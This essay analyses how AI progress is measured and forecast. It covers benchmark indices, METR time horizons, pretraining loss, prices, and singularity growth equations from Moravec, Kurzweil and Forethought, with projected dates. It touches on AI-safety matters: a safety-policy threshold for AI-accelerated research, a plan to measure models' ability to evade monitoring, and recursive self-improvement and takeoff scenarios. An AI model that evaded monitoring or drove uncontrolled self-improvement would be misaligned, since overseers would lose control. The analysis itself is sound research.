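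Epoch's index has the same problem. The sizes of its steps depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula, and other curves fit about as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, compared the curve with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, and the two explained nearly the same share of the variation. Lewis thinks replacing the curve would make little difference to the overall trend. He is more worried by the assumption that the curve has the same shape for all benchmarks, so that on every test a rise from 22% to 37% represents the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, the results show only which models are better than others.

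### The case for time horizons

METR does not present the horizon as a measure of general capability. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job. A commenter on Lewis's post said that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. The remaining dispute is whether the exponential trend is more than a test score in different units.

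A METR employee had earlier explained the trend by noting that the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and that models' raw scores on the tasks have risen at a roughly steady rate. Replacing the logistic curve for each model with something quite different still gave an exponential trend. METR partly chose the spread of lengths, but the rest is an empirical finding. Models could have failed short and long tasks equally often, in which case no time horizon would exist.

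Lewis accepts that the relation between success and task length is a finding, not a definition. Another advantage of the horizon over the raw score is that it should depend less on the choice of tasks. If METR added a hundred ten-hour tasks, most raw scores would fall sharply, but the horizons should stay about the same. In practice, horizons also vary with the tasks, as the 55% change in GPT-5's horizon shows.

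Time also has a true zero and a practical meaning. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can take over four-hour jobs instead of two-hour ones saves twice as much labour per job. Lewis thinks this is a reasonable argument for using the horizon to measure economic usefulness, but finds the two only loosely related. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

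Another reader objected that temperature is less simple than Lewis's comparison suggests. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so even kelvins are not equal steps for every purpose. Physicists still settled on a scale, after a long process in which thermometers and theory helped improve each other. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI but doubts it will come soon, partly because AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

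### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another allowed a single bend, and a third used separate lines for other models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other five allowed various degrees of acceleration, up to hyperbolic growth.

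To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the data up to some date, checked its forecasts for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, and separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on every other measure. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the test could not establish the shape of the growth.

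Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. Epoch also had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can improve models there with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much. In the earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated the acceleration at 90% on its own index from April 2024 and at 40% on METR's measure from October 2024.

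Lewis has a different explanation, that the tests changed. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, at the same time as reasoning models. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps, while most of the others are longer projects. Raw scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the single steps to the longer projects.

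A small improvement on single steps can produce a much larger improvement on whole projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such projects, while one that gets 98% right finishes 67%. If the statistical model does not fully correct for this effect, steady improvement will appear to accelerate when the projects begin.

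A smooth rescaling can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot create or remove a sudden break. If the pace doubles on a particular day on one scale, it doubles on that day on every smooth rescaling. A change of tests can produce a false break, like a ruler whose marks suddenly move closer together. Fithian's result may point to another such irregularity. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Most of that tenfold gain lies in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

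Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, and Epoch's formula may correct for this as intended. WeirdML fits both explanations because it is a single, unchanged test that developers did not train for. A fixed set of tests, hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for those of 2023, would help decide between them. Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of tests with such a wide range.

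The size of a point on a capability scale now matters for company policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from the company's internal data that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

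The published evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the index, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that adding the unreleased ones makes that explanation untenable. This answers one objection to the estimate, but not Lewis's objection that if a point near the top of the index represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, gaining twice as many points a month is the same pace as before.

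### Prediction error

Developers can also measure a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. In this stage, the model learns from large amounts of text, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that AI companies use such measures to set common limits, which no company would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

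Anthropic's chief science officer replied a month later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The next table gives figures for OpenAI's models, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

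| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3 on Epoch's index. Rescaling can't reconcile the two columns because it never changes the order of the models, so loss and the index measure different things. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons rank models in mostly the same order but space them differently.

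Kaplan has two further objections to using loss as a limit. Developers could change the measured loss by rearranging their training or the format of the test. They might also respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies calculate loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

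### Prices and effective compute

A price has a true zero and a clear unit, so it can meaningfully halve. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves every 3.2 months. The price of computing power in Nordhaus's data took about 18 months to halve.

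The rate varies with the test and the score. In one of Epoch's examples, the price of scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price fell 750-fold, halving in under two months on average. Like Nordhaus's price of light, this calculation tracks the price of a fixed service, so it cannot measure progress at the frontier. A score that no model has reached has no price, and the cost of older abilities could keep falling even if the best models stopped improving.

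Effective compute is the amount of computing that a model built with older methods would need to match a newer one. If a new method needs 10^25 operations to achieve what an older method achieved with 10^26, the new model's effective compute is ten times its actual compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so effective compute would double every 4.6 months even if developers used no more computing.

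Counting only training operations would miss much of the progress. Kaplan reports that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Effective compute is a ratio scale, but it measures an input rather than capability. Lewis points out that a model with ten times the effective compute of another is not necessarily ten times as capable.

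Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress, because money is close to what people care about. The price that customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, though not how much more capable the new model is. But a good unit doesn't make a trend safe to extend. One reader calculated that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

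### Research tasks completed without help

AI companies can also measure how much of their own work AI completes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff handed to AI agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to an estimated 46% in October.

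The success rate doubled, from 23% to 46%. The odds of success rose 2.85-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85, and the failure rate fell by 30%, from 77% to 54%. All three measures describe the same change, but extrapolating their trends gives different forecasts.

| What continues at the same pace | Doubling or halving time | Success rate in May 2027 | Success rate in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the success rate | 7 months | 92% | 184%, which is impossible |
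| Growth of the odds | 4.6 months | 71% | 87% |
| Fall of the failure rate | 13.7 months | 62% | 73% |

The odds are the most natural choice for comparison with the other measures, because when the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks grow at a constant percentage rate, scores on a scale like Epoch's rise steadily. But OpenAI's set of tasks changes. As researchers come to trust the agents more, they may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn to choose tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate it. Changes in the mix of work would also affect the overall success rate, since in October agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

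OpenAI's tasks come from real work, so they are a useful check on METR's cleaner ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data with those that forecasters derive by converting Epoch's index into METR's units. The derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap of that size is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. If the gap were constant, the doubling time would be the same on both kinds of work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months is a short period, however, and the METR horizons in this comparison are projections, many of them far above the 16 hours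 that its original tasks could measure.

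## Writing the growth equation and testing whether it depends on the unit

If AI systems take over AI research, progress may speed up in a way that past trends don't show. Forecasters model this with equations in which technology drives its own improvement, and small changes to such an equation determine whether growth stays exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity described machines more intelligent than people creating still more intelligent ones, in less and less time. In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec put this idea into equations, which he later discussed with Vinge and Ray Kurzweil.

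### From knowledge to computing power

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) used two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. One rule gives the speed that a given amount of knowledge makes possible, and another gives how fast knowledge grows. He chose units that make all the constants disappear.

He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

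dW/dt = V

Faster computers produce knowledge faster, and each piece of knowledge multiplies their speed. The solution for their speed is V = 1/(T − t), which reaches infinity at time T.

Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that people would keep working while computers gradually overtook them, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V. At first V is tiny, so Moore's law continues as before. Once computers contribute as much as people, the formula reaches infinity after exactly one of the old doubling times, which is 18 months if speed had been doubling every 18 months.

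He considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations, such as a sorting method that halves the computation, a processor design that gets twice the work from the same number of gates, and a circuit technology that fits twice the gates into the same space. Together they make a computer eight times as fast. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing.

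Moravec therefore tried weaker rules, but most still led to infinity. This happened with V = e^√W and even with V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth became exponential only with V = W. The table shows the results for three of the rules if W starts at 1 and computers do all the research.

| Rule | Knowledge at time t | Outcome |
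|---|---|---|
| V = W | e^t | exponential growth |
| V = W² | 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 |
| V = e^W | −ln(1/e − t) | infinite at t ≈ 0.37 |

In the middle row, W grows at the rate W², so 1/W falls by one unit per unit of time. Because 1/W starts at 1, it reaches zero at t = 1, when W becomes infinite.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between the two outcomes. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^p, it reaches infinity for every exponent p above 1, at time 1/(p − 1). An exponent of 2 gives t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 gives t = 100. If x starts out growing by 5% a year, one unit of time is 20 years, so with an exponent of 1.1 it reaches infinity after 200 years. A model can therefore have a mathematical singularity of no practical importance.

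Some equations give growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. If x starts at 1 when t = 0 and grows at the rate x(1 + ln x), then x = exp(e^t − 1). This is a double exponential, which means that the proportional growth rate itself grows exponentially. Squaring the bracket makes x go to infinity at t = 1.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from V = W, which gives exponential growth. But Kurzweil also writes that innovations usually multiply computing power (V), while each adds a linear increment to knowledge (W). His examples, which are similar to Moravec's, include a circuit technology, a processor design and a faster algorithm. Taken literally, his description implies V = e^W and growth to infinity. He kept V = W and called it a conservative assumption.

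He then added N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially on their own. Knowledge now grows at the rate N × V, which gives a double exponential. He also derived a double exponential from the value of networks. He valued a network of n users at about n log n, because each user gains only a little when the network doubles in size. If knowledge has a similar effect on its own growth, then dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is Moravec's intermediate case.

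Kurzweil stopped at a double exponential because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data matched that curve. The first reason doesn't favour a double exponential, which also outgrows any finite supply of matter and energy. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, adds that a formula with an infinity can still describe growth well until some factor outside the model intervenes. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them as signs of where the theory stops applying.

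The data only weakly support the second reason. Kurzweil fitted a curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century. Its doubling time falls smoothly from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. Nordhaus's price data show no such smooth fall.

Sandberg's main objection is to the assumption that N, the resources for computing, grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge, since better technology makes the economy richer. If N rises even as the tenth root of W, then dW/dt is proportional to W^1.1 and W reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil's appendix itself attributes economic growth to technology, but W stays finite in his model because the model leaves out that link.

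### Removing knowledge from the equations

Moravec's and Kurzweil's rules differ partly because nobody has a unit for knowledge, W. Suppose W is measured in Moravec's unit, and define a new unit in which the same knowledge is K = e^W. Both units rank states of knowledge in the same order, but in the new unit Moravec's rule becomes V = K, which is Kurzweil's rule. So the two men could agree about every computer and every discovery and still write different formulas for V.

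But the new unit also changes the other equation. By the chain rule, dK/dt = K × dW/dt = K × V, and since V = K, this equals K². Kurzweil's equation is dK/dt = V, which equals only K. So even in the same unit, the two models differ in how strongly faster computers speed up research.

This disagreement is easier to see in an equation without W. The growth of V equals its rise per unit of knowledge times the growth of knowledge, so dV/dt = (dV/dW) × V. The table applies this to the three rules.

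| Rule | dV/dW, written in terms of V | Growth of V | Effect of a 100-fold rise in V on its percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = W | 1 | dV/dt = V | none |
| V = W² | 2√V | dV/dt = 2V^1.5 | 10-fold rise |
| V = e^W | V | dV/dt = V² | 100-fold rise |

With knowledge eliminated from the equation, the exponent is 1, 1.5 or 2. Calculations per second have a true zero and an agreed unit, so a researcher could in principle use data to choose between these exponents. The test would compare the percentage growth rate of V at different levels of V, much as Roodman did for world output.

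Nordhaus's figures allow a rough test of the exponent. Between the midpoints of his 1945–1955 and 1995–2006 periods, computing became about ten billion times cheaper, while its yearly rate of improvement rose only from 45% to 61%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.01. With an exponent of 1.5, the rate of improvement would have risen 100,000-fold.

This rules out strong feedback during that half-century, but people did nearly all the research then. In Moravec's mixed model, where dW/dt = 1 + V, the exponent also stays close to 1 until computers contribute a substantial share of the new knowledge. Price data from before 2006 therefore cannot show what happens when AI systems do the research.

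### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling a quantity can change its doubling time, but the date at which it becomes infinite is less sensitive to rescaling. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, 40/(40 − t), both the quantity and its base-2 logarithm become infinite in year 40. The logarithm is 1 in year 20, 2 in year 30 and 3 in year 35. Between year 30 and year 37.5, the quantity doubles twice while its logarithm doubles once.

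The same holds for every rescaling that has no ceiling and gives each finite value a finite number. If x passes every finite level before year 40, so does any such function of x. A rescaling with a ceiling removes the infinity. For example, 1 − 1/x turns the same hyperbola into t/40, a straight line that rises from 0 to 1 in 40 years. A test with a maximum score could therefore show steady progress while the underlying quantity was growing toward infinity.

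| Growth of x | Growth of the logarithm of x | Date of infinity on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | linear | none |
| Double exponential | approximately exponential | none |
| Hyperbolic | slower than hyperbolic | the same date |

Kurzweil's claim that knowledge grows as a double exponential rather than an ordinary one depends on his unit of knowledge, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. Switching to a logarithmic unit does not affect his claim that knowledge will never become infinite.

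No data set contains an infinity, so this result can help compare equations but cannot confirm any of them. Sandberg describes an argument by economists that knowledge must grow exactly exponentially. In the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, an exponent φ above 1 produces infinite knowledge at a finite date in the future, and one below 1 implies zero knowledge at a finite date in the past. The economists consider both absurd, which leaves only φ = 1, or exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for all time. An equation that fails in the distant past or future may still be accurate for the decades in between.

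### How fast software improves when AI does the research

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff wrote an early version of the feedback in 1985, using quantities that are easier to count than knowledge. In Sandberg's account, money spent on AI buys artificial researchers, who join a fixed number of human computer scientists. As this community grows, the price of computing falls faster, so the same money buys more artificial researchers. Solomonoff assumed that computing per dollar had been doubling every four years. If spending initially adds the equivalent of the whole human community each year, the formula reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years. The amount of money changes the date, but the infinity comes from the form of the equations.

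In 2025 Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, asked whether better software alone could sustain such a feedback if the supply of chips stayed the same. Their central measure, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research input doubles. If researchers have put in 1,000 years of work and another 1,000 would make software four times as good, software doubles twice and r is 2.

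This defines the unit that Moravec and Kurzweil lacked. If W is the total research done so far, the level of software is A = W^r. Kurzweil's V = W corresponds to r = 1 and Moravec's V = W² to r = 2, while V = e^W would require an r that grows without limit.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if this factor is below 1, which requires r to be greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

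| r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19 months | 48 months | 171 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 8.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |

When r is 1.2, the waits shrink so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take only 9.2 years, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

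The best evidence for the value of r comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson made several adjustments to this figure and reached a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

Estimates also vary with the statistical method. In *rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini presents a paper with Davidson that defends the possibility of rapid progress. Their draft gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under constraints. A commenter pointed out that a more complex model in the source they cited has a median of 1.08. Kirk-Giannini preferred the simpler calculation because he thought it was less likely to inherit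 errors from the choice of model. Both values are above 1, though 1.08 is only slightly above it.

### Whether twice the software means twice the research

Whether r exceeds the threshold of 1 depends on how one measures software. If the level A is replaced by its square, each doubling of A counts as two doublings, so r doubles. An r of 0.8 would become 1.6 and appear to cross the threshold, although no program had changed. In general, replacing A by A^m multiplies r by m.

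The threshold also assumes that one doubling of software doubles the effective research input. Let γ be the number of times research input doubles when software doubles once. Progress accelerates if r × γ is greater than 1. Squaring the software measure doubles r but halves γ, because a doubling on the new scale is half a doubling on the old one, so their product stays the same. We therefore need estimates of both r and γ on the same scale to tell whether progress accelerates.

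This affects Davidson's estimate. The figure of 1.4 is based on doublings of training efficiency, and a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable model. He judged that each doubling of training efficiency was worth about two doublings of research input, which raised r to 2.8. He then made several adjustments, most of them downward, to allow for a fixed supply of chips and for progress becoming harder as software approaches its limits. These brought r to 1.2. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of research input, the same adjustments would give 0.6. In the table above, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.6 increases the time from six years to 171.

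Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent. He asks anyone who believes this to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why more of it would bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing produced roughly linear gains.

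That last argument has its own problem with units, since some of those gains, such as chess ratings, are measured on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the next year, is one such measure, though Lewis's criticism of it shows that an exponential curve alone does not settle how much intelligence has grown.

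Thorstad's request for a clear notion of intelligence has more force against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that gains in intelligence always bring at least proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. For software, this resembles assuming γ is at least 1. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person, only somewhat less capable, would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The argument also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

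Forethought's argument does not require a scale of intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. But doubling the number of researchers does not necessarily double the amount of useful research. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini's post observed that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good, and that identical copies lack the different ideas and training of human colleagues.

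Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The company can make n copies of Ava or hire n more engineers. The copies start with the same ideas, but they can retrain and work on different problems. The new engineers bring variety, but the company hires the best candidates first, so later recruits tend to be less able. He concluded that γ is probably close to 1. The commenter agreed that a few copies might increase output proportionally, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots.

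Kirk-Giannini's comparison is the right one here because the historical values of r come from adding human researchers, whose efforts also overlap, so the question is whether copies overlap more than people do. Progress accelerates only if γ is above 0.83 when r is 1.2, or above 0.5 when r is 2. In the first case, even a modest disadvantage for copies would stop the acceleration.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

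Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15%. Thorstad accepts that AI systems could handle large stocks of knowledge better than people, but he thinks the main difficulty lies in the problems, so any researcher, human or artificial, would face it.

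r already accounts for diminishing returns of this kind. Thorstad's other example, the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law, shows why they need not prevent acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times while the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Each doubling of chip density required about 15% more research than the last, so ideas were clearly becoming harder to find. But if each doubling of density had also doubled the research input, progress would have accelerated strongly.

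Chip progress did not accelerate, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much chip research. AI software might do twice as much AI research with each doubling, but r is much lower for software than for chips. At an r of 1.2, each doubling needs 78% more research than the last, which is close to the 100% at which acceleration stops.

Thorstad's complaint about local evidence also applies here. Past data can show that r was above 1 over the doublings researchers have already achieved, but a thousandfold improvement requires ten more. He suspects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the latest growth in AI capability. Recent progress therefore gives no sign of a general limit, but it doesn't show how many doublings remain.

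A bottleneck could stop the acceleration sooner. Thorstad notes that if only nine-tenths of a process can go faster, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. This limit would apply to AI research if 90% of the time went to thinking and coding, which AI can speed up, and 10% went to waiting for experiments, which it cannot.

| Speed of thinking and coding | Speed of research as a whole | γ at that point |
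|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.08 |

If r is 1.2, acceleration ends before thinking and coding have doubled in speed, because γ has fallen below 0.83 by then. If r is 2, acceleration continues until they are nine times as fast. Software keeps improving afterwards, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The calculation assumes that researchers will always need the same experiments. Davidson and Eth expect AI systems to find ways around this need, for example by learning more from small experiments or by improving existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. That would postpone the limit, though nobody knows by how much. Thorstad also lists factories, raw materials and energy as bottlenecks. These would slow the production of new chips, but they matter less to a feedback loop that works through better software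 on existing chips.

Research that runs five or nine times as fast would still be a dramatic change, even without further acceleration. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth.

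AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* measures progress in human research time instead of doublings of software. It lists a series of milestones, beginning with an AI that surpasses the best human programmers, and estimates how long people without AI would take to get from each milestone to the next. It then divides that time by the average speed-up from AI, so a step that would take people 12 years takes two if AI makes research six times as fast. This unit resembles the one in Moravec's first equation, where people working at a steady pace add one unit of knowledge per unit of time. Using it avoids the need to define a doubling of software, but the number of human years in each step is a judgment about research that nobody has done yet, whereas researchers can at least estimate r from past data.

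## Projecting a date and stating its uncertainty

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the date at which it will cross a threshold follows from

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes about half the time, is a convenient example because METR publishes both levels and doubling times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A work month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. The table shows when models would reach each horizon under METR's three doubling times.

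| Doubling time | Models included | Work month | Work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | from 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | from 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 197 days | from 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The shorter doubling times may be too optimistic for this purpose because they include the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Fithian identified, which the leading models have already passed.

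### How errors move the date

If the present horizon is half as long as estimated, every target arrives one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets, because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle row above, which put the work-year target in September 2028.

| Changed assumption | Date of the work year |
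|---|---|
| Present horizon is 66 hours | November 2027 |
| Present horizon is 5.3 hours | March 2029 |
| Doubling takes 107 days | April 2028 |
| Doubling takes 161 days | May 2029 |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time | December 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | January 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | October 2029 |

The first two rows use the ends of the 95% confidence interval that Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6, and the next two use METR's interval for the doubling time. For the work month, uncertainty in the starting value alone gives a range from July 2026 to November 2027, which at 16 months is about as long as the forecast wait.

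The last two rows look like small changes, and over the first two doublings they shift the curve by only about 13 days, which no one could detect in METR's data. Later they matter a great deal. If the first doubling takes time T and each one takes 10% less than the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for all the doublings approaches 10T. The horizon would become infinite in September 2029 if the first doubling took 131 days, or in June 2031 if it took 197 days. This is hyperbolic growth again, produced by an adjustment that seems modest.

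The target may also be larger than necessary. Cotra doubts that many tasks are really a year long. A company normally breaks a year-long software project into milestones and divides them among several people, which wouldn't be useful for an hour of debugging. If AI systems could divide projects the same way, a horizon of 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. At 131 days per doubling, they would reach it in January 2027, 20 months before the one-work-year horizon. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

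Her forecasts show how quickly a starting value can go out of date. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March she expected more than 100 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December would require the horizon to double every 108 days. She also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to check the forecast.

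### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

People projected dates for accelerating progress long before computers. The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal in *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907. He estimated that the useful power the world obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, counting both larger output and better engines. He expected Americans living in 2000 to control unlimited power.

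Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal power by 1,024 over the twentieth century, but coal output rose only roughly sixfold. Even if each ton yielded ten times as much useful power by the end of the century, coal power would have grown 60-fold, doubling every 17 years. Other fuels had also replaced coal in many uses, which made coal power a worse proxy for the power available to people.

In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the one before. If the mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about 17 years and the next, which he called ethereal, about four, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

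Adams's rule gives different dates in different units of time because it takes the square root of a duration. In years, the square root of 300 is about 17. But 300 years is also 30 decades, whose square root is about 5.5 decades, or 55 years. Counting in decades would have moved his limit from 1921 to 1978. Counting in months would have moved it to 1905, four years before he wrote the essay. A forecast based on a constant doubling time gives the same date whether that time is expressed in years or months. Adams also never specified what anyone would observe when thought reached its limit, so there was no way to confirm his rule even if the year was right.

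### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made a forecast that is much easier to check. In a 1960 article in *Science* they fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. With t for the year, their formula was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

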